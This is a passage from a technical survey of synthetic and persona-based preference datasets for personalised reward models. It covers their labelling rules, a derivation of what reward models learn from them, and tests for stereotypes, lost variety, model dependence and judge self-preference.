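An example with two reward models shows how this creates different tastes. If the models give response A scores of 2 and 0, and response B scores of 1 and 1.5, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A, with a total of 1.6 against 1.1 for B. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers B, with a total of 1.35 against 0.6 for A. Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating positive numbers that add up to one. At low values of the parameter that controls the spread, each user's preferences nearly match those of a single reward model, while at high values all the users become alike.

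These users disagree more than the personas did. A majority shared the same favourite response for only about half of the prompts. For roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were somebody's favourite, compared with 30% for the personas. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since there were 1,000 mixed users and only 500 personas, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual favourite.

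The disagreement comes from differences between ten reward models, and none of the weights corresponds to a doctor or a manager. To represent doctors, a developer would first have to collect doctors' actual choices and then find the weights that best predict them.

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from the American public. They scored how closely the two distributions of answers matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the whole US population and did better than the language models in an earlier study for 59 of 60 demographic groups. But the same simulated population was compared with every group. It scored 0.817 for conservatives and 0.833 for liberals, which doesn't show that it captures the differences between them. OpenAI's small early model ada also scored higher than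 the far more capable text-davinci-003 for all the groups shown in the paper's main comparison, so a high score doesn't require much understanding of a group.

The paper presents the users as a testbed for personalisation methods and doesn't claim that they faithfully represent human behaviour. Researchers still use them this way. *PAFO* (2026), which concerns fairness between users in reward modelling, simulates 100 users with weighted reward models. It also simulates 500 users, each with one of only five preference types, on a dataset that matches DSP's description.

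### Labels based on general quality

Some datasets made for a particular audience or field assign preference labels without using a persona. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built 31,034 preference pairs from dictionary entries to train models that teach ten African languages to English speakers. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the preferred answers, and much smaller models in the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families wrote the rejected ones.

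As in the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, the label depends on the assumption that the stronger model gives the better answer. That is plausible for languages with little training text, since small models are likely to make mistakes in them. But a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer doesn't show which of two correct explanations a learner would prefer. Native speakers checked 100 random samples in each language. They can judge the language well, but the intended users are English-speaking beginners, who may need a different explanation from the one a native speaker would approve.

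The pairs did help in training. Belay and colleagues scored the model's answers by their overlap with reference answers, which doesn't measure learners' preferences. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on tutoring dialogues raised its score from 25.5 to 28.5, and adding DPO on the pairs raised it to 30.0. DPO without the dialogues reached only 25.9. They conclude that a model needs some knowledge of the language before preference training is useful.

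In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a list of subjects instead of roles. They took 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes and had GPT-4 write 27,715 prompts about them. This avoids a weakness of DSP, whose queries rarely concern the work of the professions it is meant to represent. For each prompt, 65 models wrote responses, which a clustering method reduced to five, always keeping GPT-4's.

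GPT-4 then compared the responses two at a time, scoring relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It scored each pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of position, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Although the queries in TaP are specific to a subject, the four criteria have equal weight in every subject. Jin and colleagues note that a medical application might put more weight on correctness, but they chose equal weights because they wanted data for general-purpose models.

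To check the labels, three PhD students with research interests in computer science judged 300 of the pairs. They agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 79% to 89%. This is good evidence that GPT-4's choices resemble those of educated readers, but weaker evidence about whether a lawyer or a vet would make the same choices in their own field.

The main differences between the methods are as follows:

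| Dataset or method | Preferred response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | ChatGPT with the field's role prompt | Another field's response or the Alpaca answer | Construction | Treats how a persona writes as what a profession prefers |
| PERSONA | GPT-4's rewrite for a profile | GPT-4's answer without the profile | Construction | No check by people who fit the profiles |
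| Personalized Soups | Tulu-30B's response to a stated preference | Its second attempt, or a neutral or negative response | GPT-4 for two attempts, construction for the rest | The developer decides which attributes a group wants |
| Multifaceted Collection | GPT-4-Turbo's answer to a system message | Its answer to a different system message | Construction | The rejected answer may fit the message equally well |
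| Judging in character | Any existing response | Any other existing response | A judge with a profile | The profile may hardly affect the choice |
| PersonalLLM | The highest-scoring of eight responses | The lowest-scoring of the eight | Weighted scores from ten reward models | The weights don't represent a known group |
| AfriLangTutor | Gemini-2.5-Pro's answer | A much smaller model's answer | Construction | Differences in correctness hide learners' preferences |
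| TaP | The higher-scoring of two models' responses | The lower-scoring one | GPT-4, using four general criteria | Applies one standard to all subjects |

### How much the simulated users disagree

The choice of method also determines how much the users in a dataset disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Personalized Soups and PersonalLLM with a human-labelled dataset in which annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. It used the five annotators with the most labels as the users in the human dataset, and eight individual reward models as the users in PersonalLLM.

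| Measure | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Synthetic | Synthetic | Human |
| Number of users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority label | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

The near-total disagreement in Personalized Soups comes from its design, which pairs users with opposite preferences. PersonalLLM looks more natural on this measure, but one of its users agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues treat this as a minority viewpoint, though the "user" is a reward model whose scores differ from the others'. None of the five human annotators disagreed with the majority nearly that often. But five people judging summaries are a narrow sample, and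 people might disagree more about open-ended advice.

The comparison did not include DSP or PERSONA, but their labelling rules determine what it would have found. In DSP, whenever two fields label the same pair, their labels always disagree. In PERSONA, each rewrite is for one persona, so no two personas have labels for the same pair, and the labels alone can't show how much the personas disagree.

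These differences affect conclusions about training methods. Dong and colleagues found that adapting reward models to individual users helped most on Personalized Soups, where users disagree most, and helped little on the Reddit summaries. A large gain on synthetic users may therefore reflect how much disagreement the designers built in. To learn whether doctors need their own reward model, a developer first has to find out how often doctors disagree with other users.

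Simulated users are also more consistent than people. A fixed formula or rule always returns the same label for the same pair, so Dong and colleagues give both synthetic datasets a consistency of 1. The Reddit data had no repeated judgements, so they couldn't measure its annotators' consistency, but they argue from survey research that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. A reward model could in principle predict every choice of a simulated user, but not every choice of a doctor who sometimes changes their mind on a second reading.

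## What a reward model learns from role-prompted pairs

The labelling rule in DSP determines what a reward model can learn from the data. We can derive what it learns from that rule and the Bradley-Terry loss, though the DSP paper doesn't do so.

### The score that fits the labels best

For a query $x$ and a field such as Academy, let $p(y \mid x, \text{role})$ be the probability that the generator writes response $y$ given the field's role prompt, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the rejected response is $y$. In DSP, $q$ is the average over four sources: the three other role prompts and the Normal answer.

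Two responses, A and B, can form a pair in two ways. If the role prompt produces A and another source produces B, the label favours A. This happens with probability $p(A)\,q(B)$, leaving out $x$ and the role for brevity. If the role prompt produces B and another source produces A, the label favours B, with probability $p(B)\,q(A)$. Among all pairs of these two responses, the share of labels that favour A is therefore

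$$\frac{p(A)\,q(B)}{p(A)\,q(B) + p(B)\,q(A)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability, $\sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$, equals this share. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log \frac{p(A)}{q(A)} - \log \frac{p(B)}{q(B)}$$

The same equation holds for any two responses, so the best-fitting score is

$$r(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{role}) - \log q(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

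where $c(x)$ can be any constant for the query, because it cancels in every comparison.

For example, suppose the probabilities for two responses are as follows:

| Response | With the role prompt ($p$) | From the other sources ($q$) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Pairs that favour A occur with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and pairs that favour B with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A wins 12 out of every 14 of these pairs, so the best-fitting reward model assigns a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, to A being preferred. The gap of 1.79 between the two scores gives the same probability.

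The score measures how much more typical a response is of the role prompt than of the other sources. It includes no judgement from the target community. If every researcher preferred the manager's answers, the Academy pairs and the best-fitting score would not change. The score matches researchers' preferences only to the extent that they like the kinds of responses that the generator writes more often with the researcher prompt than without it.

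The formula assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. DSP has only one response from each source for each query, so a real reward model has to rely on features that recur across queries, such as technical vocabulary or a greeting to "folks". With enough data, arbitrary labels like those on the "I love" sentences mostly cancel out. If the researcher and manager prompts produce such sentences about equally often, neither sentence gains much advantage.

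The reward model also learns no preference about qualities that all the sources share. Suppose each source makes a factual error in one answer out of ten, regardless of style. Errors are then equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the reward model doesn't penalise them and can score a false answer in the style of a poet above a true one in plain prose.

Training a language model against this score can also exaggerate the role. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal language model is proportional to

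$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{role})}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and DPO has the same optimum. If the model starts out writing like $q$ and $\beta$ is 1, training ends at $p$, which is what the role prompt produced in the first place. A smaller $\beta$ goes further. At 0.5 the ratio is squared, so A has a weight of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The trained model then writes A nine times as often as B, although the generator with the role prompt writes it only one and a half times as often. OPAD, which shifts next-word probabilities in a similar way, lost more comparisons than it won when Zhu and colleagues applied it too strongly.

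### Three stages of training

Cheng and colleagues trained each field's reward model in three stages:

1. **Base model.** They started from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, or from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on text-davinci-003's answers.
2. **General tuning.** They added the output layer for the score and trained the model on the Helpful and Harmless datasets, about 91,000 pairs in which human annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful response. Some runs also used two other general datasets, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM.
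3. **Domain tuning.** They continued training on the DSP pairs for a single field.

The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher:

| Base model | General tuning | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and Art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 75.30 | 71.46 | 85.00 | 79.88 | 77.91 |
| LLaMA | None | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
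| Alpaca | Helpful and Harmless | 79.24 | 73.81 | 86.93 | 81.43 | 80.35 |
| LLaMA | Helpful and Harmless | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
| LLaMA | All general data | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

General tuning raised LLaMA's average from 77.9% to 83.1%. Training on human judgements of helpfulness therefore made the model better at picking out the output of a role prompt, although those judgements contain no information about researchers or managers. A likely reason is that the score layer starts untrained and improves with training on any comparison of responses. The third stage, a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, may have been too short to train it fully on its own. The paper gives that rate as $10^{-6}$, while the command on the repository page, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, uses $10^{-7}$. Adding the other general datasets did not raise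 the average further.

Since the test labels follow the same rule as the training labels, the 83% is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the answer from the field's role prompt higher, not the share of practitioners' choices it predicted. Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% on such a test if the sources overlap. In the example with A and B, it does best by always choosing A, which is correct in six cases out of seven. The ranking of the fields fits this explanation. Accuracy is highest for Entertainment, where the host's jokes are easy to spot, and lowest for Business, whose answers often read like the Academy ones. These figures can't show whether talk show hosts have clearer preferences than managers.

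Cheng and colleagues also tried adding an imitation loss, which trains the model to write the preferred responses as well as to score them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation loss is the negative log-probability of the query and the preferred response. Adding it in the third stage with a weight $\mu$ of 1 lowered accuracy on Business from 78.2% to 72.8%. With a weight of 0.1, the average accuracy across the four fields barely changed, at 82.9%.

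Cheng and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.1 for the imitation loss because they found that it preserves general preferences significantly better. The final accuracies in the paper's appendix give this little support. The geometric mean of the Helpful and Harmless accuracies was 72.8% before domain tuning. After tuning without the imitation loss, it was between 71.3% and 72.7%, depending on the field, so there was little forgetting on these tests for the loss to prevent. Adding the loss changed these figures by no more than 0.3 points and slightly lowered them in two of the four fields.

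### The Normal result

The fifth set of pairs, which ranks text-davinci-003's Normal answers above gpt-3.5-turbo's role-prompted ones, gives the clearest sign of what the labels can teach. These are the accuracies of LLaMA-based models that had general tuning on the Helpful and Harmless data:

| Domain tuning | Own DSP test pairs | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
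| None | – | 73.00 | 72.53 | 64.02 | 90.81 |
| Academy | 80.94 | 70.71 | 73.53 | 64.02 | 87.82 |
| Business | 78.16 | 70.28 | 73.40 | 60.98 | 86.78 |
| Entertainment | 88.29 | 71.73 | 70.80 | 55.34 | 77.77 |
| Literature and Art | 84.87 | 72.66 | 72.79 | 62.35 | 89.11 |
| Normal | 92.10 | 68.24 | 73.27 | 39.02 | 33.05 |

The Normal model has the highest accuracy on its own test pairs, as the derivation predicts if two different generators are easier to tell apart than two role prompts for the same one. But tuning on Normal lowered accuracy on GPT-4-LLM from 90.8% to 33.1%, while tuning on Business lowered it only to 86.8%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the Normal model had learned a rule that ranks most of these pairs in the wrong order. It kept at least some of its general preferences, since its accuracy rose slightly on Harmless and fell by less than five points on Helpful.

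The origin of the GPT-4-LLM pairs suggests an explanation. For *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to the same 52,000 Alpaca instructions that the DSP queries come from. The answers came from three models: GPT-4 itself, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, an older open model. Cheng and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs. Peng and colleagues call text-davinci-003 GPT-3.5 when describing the Alpaca data, so the GPT-3.5 answers probably come from the model that wrote DSP's Normal responses, and may be the same texts.

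If so, the Normal set trained the reward model to favour text-davinci-003, which lowered the reward model's accuracy on the GPT-4-LLM test. Suppose GPT-4 always ranked its own answer first, text-davinci-003's second and OPT-IML's third. Each instruction would then give three pairs, and a reward model that ranked text-davinci-003 first and GPT-4 last would get one of them right. Its accuracy would be 33.3%, close to the observed 33.1%, although other combinations of errors would give the same figure.

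Length could also explain the result. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to write longer answers than GPT-3.5, and in several of the DSP samples the Normal answer is by far the shortest. For example, the Normal answer on the effects of climate change has 54 words, while the Academy answer has about 180. A reward model that learned to prefer short answers from such pairs would give GPT-4's answers lower scores. But the Normal answer is longer than the Academy one when the user asks for a story of under 40 words about a musician.

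The fall on WebGPT, from 64.0% to 39.0%, is harder to explain by recognition of text-davinci-003, because the pairs there are answers from OpenAI's browser-assisted models, scored by human annotators. A preference for short answers would explain the fall if the annotators tended to favour longer ones. The DSP paper tests neither explanation, and both could be partly right.

Models trained without general tuning show the same effect in the other direction. After training only on Academy pairs, LLaMA agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 83.7% of the GPT-4-LLM test, although it was close to chance on Helpful (54.3%), Harmless (49.7%) and WebGPT (51.5%). After training only on Normal pairs, it agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 26.1% of the same test. The Normal answer is always a rejected response in the Academy set, so the model probably learned to give lower scores to text-davinci-003's answers, which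 GPT-4 would often have rated below its own. But the Normal answer is also rejected in the Entertainment set, and training on that set alone gave only 41.7% agreement, so the style of the preferred responses must matter too.

The Academy model may score 83.7% simply because both sets of pairs rank text-davinci-003 below a newer OpenAI model. The score alone doesn't show that researchers' preferences resemble general quality.

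### Forgetting after training on DSP

Training a language model on such pairs can make it less accurate on general questions. Lee and colleagues introduced BAPO in 2024 to address this side effect. They used DPO to tune Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion parameters, on each DSP field in turn, then tested it on general questions. The loss of accuracy depended on the field. For example, tuning on Literature lowered accuracy on Science QA, a set of science questions, more than tuning on Academy did.

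They traced the problem to the model's original answers. DPO is meant to lower the probability of the rejected response, but it also lowered the probability of the answer that Phi-3-mini would have given before training. That answer isn't in the preference pair, so nothing in the DPO loss protects it. BAPO adds a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

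Here $y_b$ is the original answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which Lee and colleagues set to 5. The extra term is zero as long as the model gives the original answer at least as much probability as it did before training.

DPO lowered accuracy on Science QA from 79.8% to 78.5% on average across the four fields, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between fields. With BAPO, average accuracy was 80.9% and the standard deviation was 1.1 points. The average losses from DPO were small, and some scores on other tests improved.

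One sample in the paper shows a more serious failure. A user asks how much water to put into a melon to turn it into a watermelon. The model tuned on Literature with DPO recommends a cup of water for every pound of melon and continues in verse. The BAPO version also writes in a flowery style, but says that it can't be done. This loss of accuracy is consistent with the best-fitting score, which rewards poetic style and does not depend on accuracy if poets and non-poets in the data are equally accurate.

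The evidence on forgetting does not depend on whether the DSP labels are valid. The correct answers in Science QA are the same whatever the role prompt, so the experiment is good evidence that BAPO can protect a model's knowledge while changing its style. Training on a poet's actual preferences might cause more or less forgetting than training on these labels.

Lee and colleagues also report how often the tuned model favours the preferred response in validation pairs. The rate was 87.1% with DPO and 97.0% with BAPO. With Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, the two methods were nearly equal, at 98.2% and 98.3%. These figures, too, measure how well a model separates the styles.

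However, the 97.0% isn't comparable with the reward models' 83.1%. Each preferred response appears in four pairs, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the pairs for a query together when they made the validation set. If they split the pairs at random, nearly every preferred response in the validation set also appeared in training.

### Simulated minorities

*PAFO*, from June 2026, uses its 500 simulated users to study how a shared reward model can fail users with unusual tastes. Each user always prefers the answers of one DSP source. The paper assigns 60% of the users to Academy, 25% to Business and 5% each to Entertainment, Literature and Normal, and treats the last three groups as minorities. The pairs follow DSP's labelling rule, but each query has only one rejected response, chosen at random from those of the other four sources.

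A standard reward model without information about the user was correct on 78.8% of the majority users' test pairs but only 31.5% of the minority users' pairs. The unequal shares of users are enough to produce this gap. The model gives each response one score for all users, and if it could recognise the source of each response, the best score would be the logarithm of that source's share of the users. An Academy answer would then beat a Literature one with probability 0.60/0.65, or 92%.

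For a Literature user, the preferred response would then lose to Academy and Business answers and tie with Entertainment and Normal ones. If a tie counts as half right, the expected accuracy is 25%, not far from the observed 31.5%. The low accuracy reflects the proportions the designers chose and doesn't measure how hard it is to predict a Literature user's preferences.

The PAFO method has three main parts:

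- **Information about the user.** The reward model receives a learned vector for each user, together with examples of earlier responses that the user liked.
- **Specialist models.** A separate reward model for each group learns from that group's pairs.
- **Distillation.** A single model learns to reproduce the score gaps of the specialists, so that it doesn't need to know a new user's group when it is in use.

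With PAFO, accuracy for minority users rose from 31.5% to 74.5%, while accuracy for the majority stayed at 78.7%. Most of the gain came from the information about the user. P-RLHF, which PAFO builds on, already reached 69.7% for the minority and 78.4% for the majority. Giving minority pairs more weight in training raised the minority figure to 72.7% but lowered the majority figure to 76.4%.

The last gain, from 72.7% to 74.5%, is small. If each of the 75 minority users has 20 test pairs, as in the paper's other dataset, the difference is 26 pairs out of 1,500. PAFO's clearer advantage over reweighting is that it didn't reduce accuracy for the majority.

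The examples of liked responses make the task easier than predicting a person's choice. They come from the same role prompt as the response the model has to identify, so it can succeed by matching styles. In one test case, a Literature user asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. The preferred response is a rhyme about polishing a CV. The rejected one opens with "As an experienced researcher, I would say", which repeats the wording of the role prompt. A reward model can distinguish the two without having learned what poets value. According to the paper, P-RLHF ranked this pair incorrectly and PAFO ranked it correctly.

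One of the minorities, Normal users, also has no counterpart among people. A Normal user always prefers text-davinci-003's answer to anything gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in a role. This pattern is rare in the data and a model can learn it, so improving accuracy for Normal users is a reasonable test of an algorithm, but it isn't evidence that any actual group is treated more fairly.

The experiment shows that one reward model can learn several conflicting labelling rules, including rare ones, without losing accuracy on the common ones. The labels suit this test because the designers know exactly which rule each simulated user follows. The paper's stated limitations are the lack of a human audit and the assumption that each user's preferences stay the same. Real users may not divide into groups like these, and what a user prefers may depend on the task, as when a poet wants job advice in plain prose.

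## How the generator's habits enter the data, and tests that reveal them

A reward model trained on role-prompted pairs learns what the generator writes more often in a role than outside it, including the generator's habits. If the generator writes long sentences whenever it plays a doctor, long sentences get labeled as something doctors prefer. When a judge chooses the preferred response, the judge's habits enter the labels too. A developer can find many of these habits without consulting the target community, by changing one part of the procedure at a time and counting how many labels change.

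### Counting changed labels

To test a judge's labels, the developer shows the judge the same pairs again with a change, such as a reworded role prompt, and counts the pairs in which the judge now prefers the other response.

Labels by construction need an extra step. The rule always favours the response from the role prompt, so new wording changes the responses but not the label. The developer therefore has to take a fixed set of response pairs and work out which response in each pair the old and new versions of the data would favour. The best-fitting score for a response is $\log p - \log q$, where $p$ is its probability under the role prompt and $q$ is its probability under the other sources. With an open-weight generator, which anyone can download and run, the developer can calculate the probability of any text under each prompt.

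In the earlier example, the ratio of $p$ to $q$ was 3 for response A and 0.5 for response B, so A was labelled as preferred. Suppose a reworded role prompt changes $p$ to 0.15 for A and 0.7 for B, while $q$ stays at 0.1 and 0.4. The ratios become 1.5 and 1.75, so the label switches to B even though the responses are unchanged. With a closed model that doesn't reveal these probabilities, the developer can train one reward model on each version of the data and compare their scores on the fixed pairs.

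Some labels change by chance. A judge can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, and two reward models trained from different random starts will disagree on close pairs, so the developer should also repeat the procedure with nothing changed. If 4% of labels change on a plain repeat and 13% change after rewording, the wording accounts for roughly nine percentage points.

### Stereotypes

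Language models learn from text that rarely identifies its author. When a passage names a group, it is often about the group, and the author may well be an outsider. A short label such as "a blind person" can therefore make a model write the way sighted people write about blind people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) calls this misportrayal.

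Wang and colleagues tested whether models answering as a member of a demographic group sound more like actual members or like outsiders imitating them. The study used 3,200 participants in the United States, 16 demographic identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets using six measures of similarity. When the models described life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On political questions, the same was true in 27 of 48. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

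The effect wasn't universal, and it disappeared in annotation tasks, such as deciding whether a message was toxic, where the persona made little difference to the models' answers. Choosing between two finished responses is closer to annotation than to open-ended writing, so stereotypes may be a greater risk when the persona writes the responses than when it judges them.

None of the 16 identities was an occupation. Doctors and researchers publish a lot in their own voice, which should give a model better material than it has for some demographic groups. But much of that writing is for colleagues, so a model may depend more on fiction and patients' accounts to imitate how a doctor talks to patients. The DSP role prompts add to the risk of an outsider's portrayal because they describe each profession from outside, as rational, decisive or witty.

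A developer can test for stereotypes by varying the wording of the role. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected role prompts from 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role:

- **Direct:** "You are a Hispanic woman."
- **Third person:** "Think of a Hispanic woman."
- **Interview:** a short exchange in which the persona answers questions about their identity.

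They combined these with three ways of conveying the identity, including a surname with a title, such as "Ms. Garcia". They tried the resulting nine wordings with 15 demographic groups and five open models.

OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when the prompt used the third-person wording and stated the identity outright, but none when the prompt stated the same identity in the interview wording. Every prompt was in English. Across the five models, interviews and surnames also produced fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, such as "heritage" and "resilience". Wang and colleagues likewise found that names usually brought answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote.

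Lutz and colleagues measured self-descriptions and survey answers, so their results don't show how many preference labels would change with the wording of the prompt. For a dataset like DSP, the developer could replace "You are an experienced researcher" with "Think of an experienced researcher" or an interview in which the persona describes their job, then count the changed labels on the fixed pairs. The new versions have to keep the same content, because adding a word like "rigorous" would change the persona. If a label changes when the content stays the same, it can't be a dependable record of what researchers prefer. This test won't detect a stereotype that appears under every wording.

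### Lost variety

Members of a target community disagree with each other, but a role prompt tends to produce the answers of one typical member. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which discourages unusual answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories in 100 attempts. When prompted to answer as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant used both "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated.

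Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey answers. Llama-3.3-70B was good at finding a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999.

This loss of variety can reverse a label. Suppose 30% of doctors would answer a question with a brief warning, and the other sources produce that answer 5% of the time. If the role prompt reproduced the doctors' variety, the best-fitting score for the warning would be $\log(0.30/0.05)$, or 1.79. If the generator writes the warning only 1% of the time when prompted as a doctor, the score is $\log(0.01/0.05)$, or −1.61. The reward model then penalises an answer that 30% of doctors would give.

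Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, does little to help. Wang and colleagues raised it for GPT-4 from 1.0 to 1.4. The answers matched people's in their share of unusual words only at 1.4, where they were partly nonsensical. They still fell short on the three other measures of variety.

The test for lost variety compares the spread of responses within a role with the spread between roles. DSP has one response per role for each query, so the developer has to generate more. Ten responses from each of four roles to 200 queries would take 8,000 calls. An embedding model then converts each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For each query, the developer calculates two averages:

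$$W = \text{mean distance between two responses from the same role}$$
$$B = \text{mean distance between two responses from different roles}$$

If $W$ and $B$ are about equal, the role prompts make no detectable difference, as with DSP's "I love" sentences from the researcher and the manager. If $W$ is much smaller than $B$, each role has its own narrow way of answering, which is a warning sign because two doctors can easily disagree with each other as much as a doctor disagrees with a manager. Deleting giveaway phrases such as "As an experienced researcher" before measuring helps, since they increase $B$ without changing the advice.

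More detailed personas can increase $W$. Of the persona types Wang and colleagues compared, including those based on race, gender or age, short random biographies gave the widest range of answers for three of the four models. A developer could describe twenty different doctors, including a rural family doctor and a hospital cardiologist, but the developer would then decide how much the doctors differ and on what.

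### Dependence on the model

The same role prompt can produce different preferences in different models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model a traveller's persona, a departure airport and a list of 300 destinations, and had it assign a probability to each destination. They repeated parts of the study with restaurants and household products.

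To compare two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. These are the averages for air travel with Llama models:

| What changes | Divergence |
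|---|---|
| Model size, from 8 to 405 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| Model size, from 8 to 70 billion | 0.47 |
| Model size, from 70 to 405 billion | 0.36 |
| The persona's age | 0.33 |
| The departure airport, from regional to hub | 0.31 |
| The persona's education | 0.26 |
| Whether there is a persona at all | 0.13 |

The 70- and 405-billion-parameter models chose the same favourite destination for only 30% of the 20 personas. In a separate analysis, model size explained about 46% of the variance in how many destinations received any probability, while the persona explained essentially none. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

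Huang and colleagues' evidence supports this for rewording in the strict sense, since five paraphrases of the prompt changed their measures by only about 10% on average, but it is weaker for changes to the persona. The gap between the two larger Llama models overlaps statistically with the effects of age and departure airport. For Qwen and Mistral, they compared model sizes in only one setting and found divergences of 0.14 to 0.28. Llama's divergences in that setting were 0.17 to 0.33, about the same range as the effects of changing the persona or airport. They had no record of where real travellers want to go, so the results can't show which model comes closest to real travellers' preferences.

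A model's choices can identify it even when it writes no prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier given only the selections identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. So rewriting the responses in a neutral style would not remove everything particular to a generator.

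To test for model dependence, the developer regenerates a few hundred queries with a model from another family, using the same role prompts, and compares the labels that the two versions imply for the fixed pairs. If a judge assigns the labels, the developer keeps the responses and replaces only the judge. If the two versions agree on 72% of pairs and each favours the first response half the time, Cohen's kappa is $(0.72 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.44$. On the other 28% of pairs, the label depends on which model the developer used.

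High agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because even models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and often from one another's output. They can therefore share a mistaken idea of what doctors want.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text it generated itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed this with news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, with no label showing who wrote either. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models that became better at it also favoured those summaries more strongly.

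Later work attributes most of a judge's apparent preference for its own wrong answers to its difficulty with the questions. A model that gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of answers to it, so it may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated each comparison, replacing the judge's own answer with an equally poor one from another model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% probability of being the better answer, only 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

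Over 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would report exceeded this control. On the news summaries from the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on its judgement.

Chae and colleagues also found no general self-preference when their ten models rated selections of story elements without knowing the source. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

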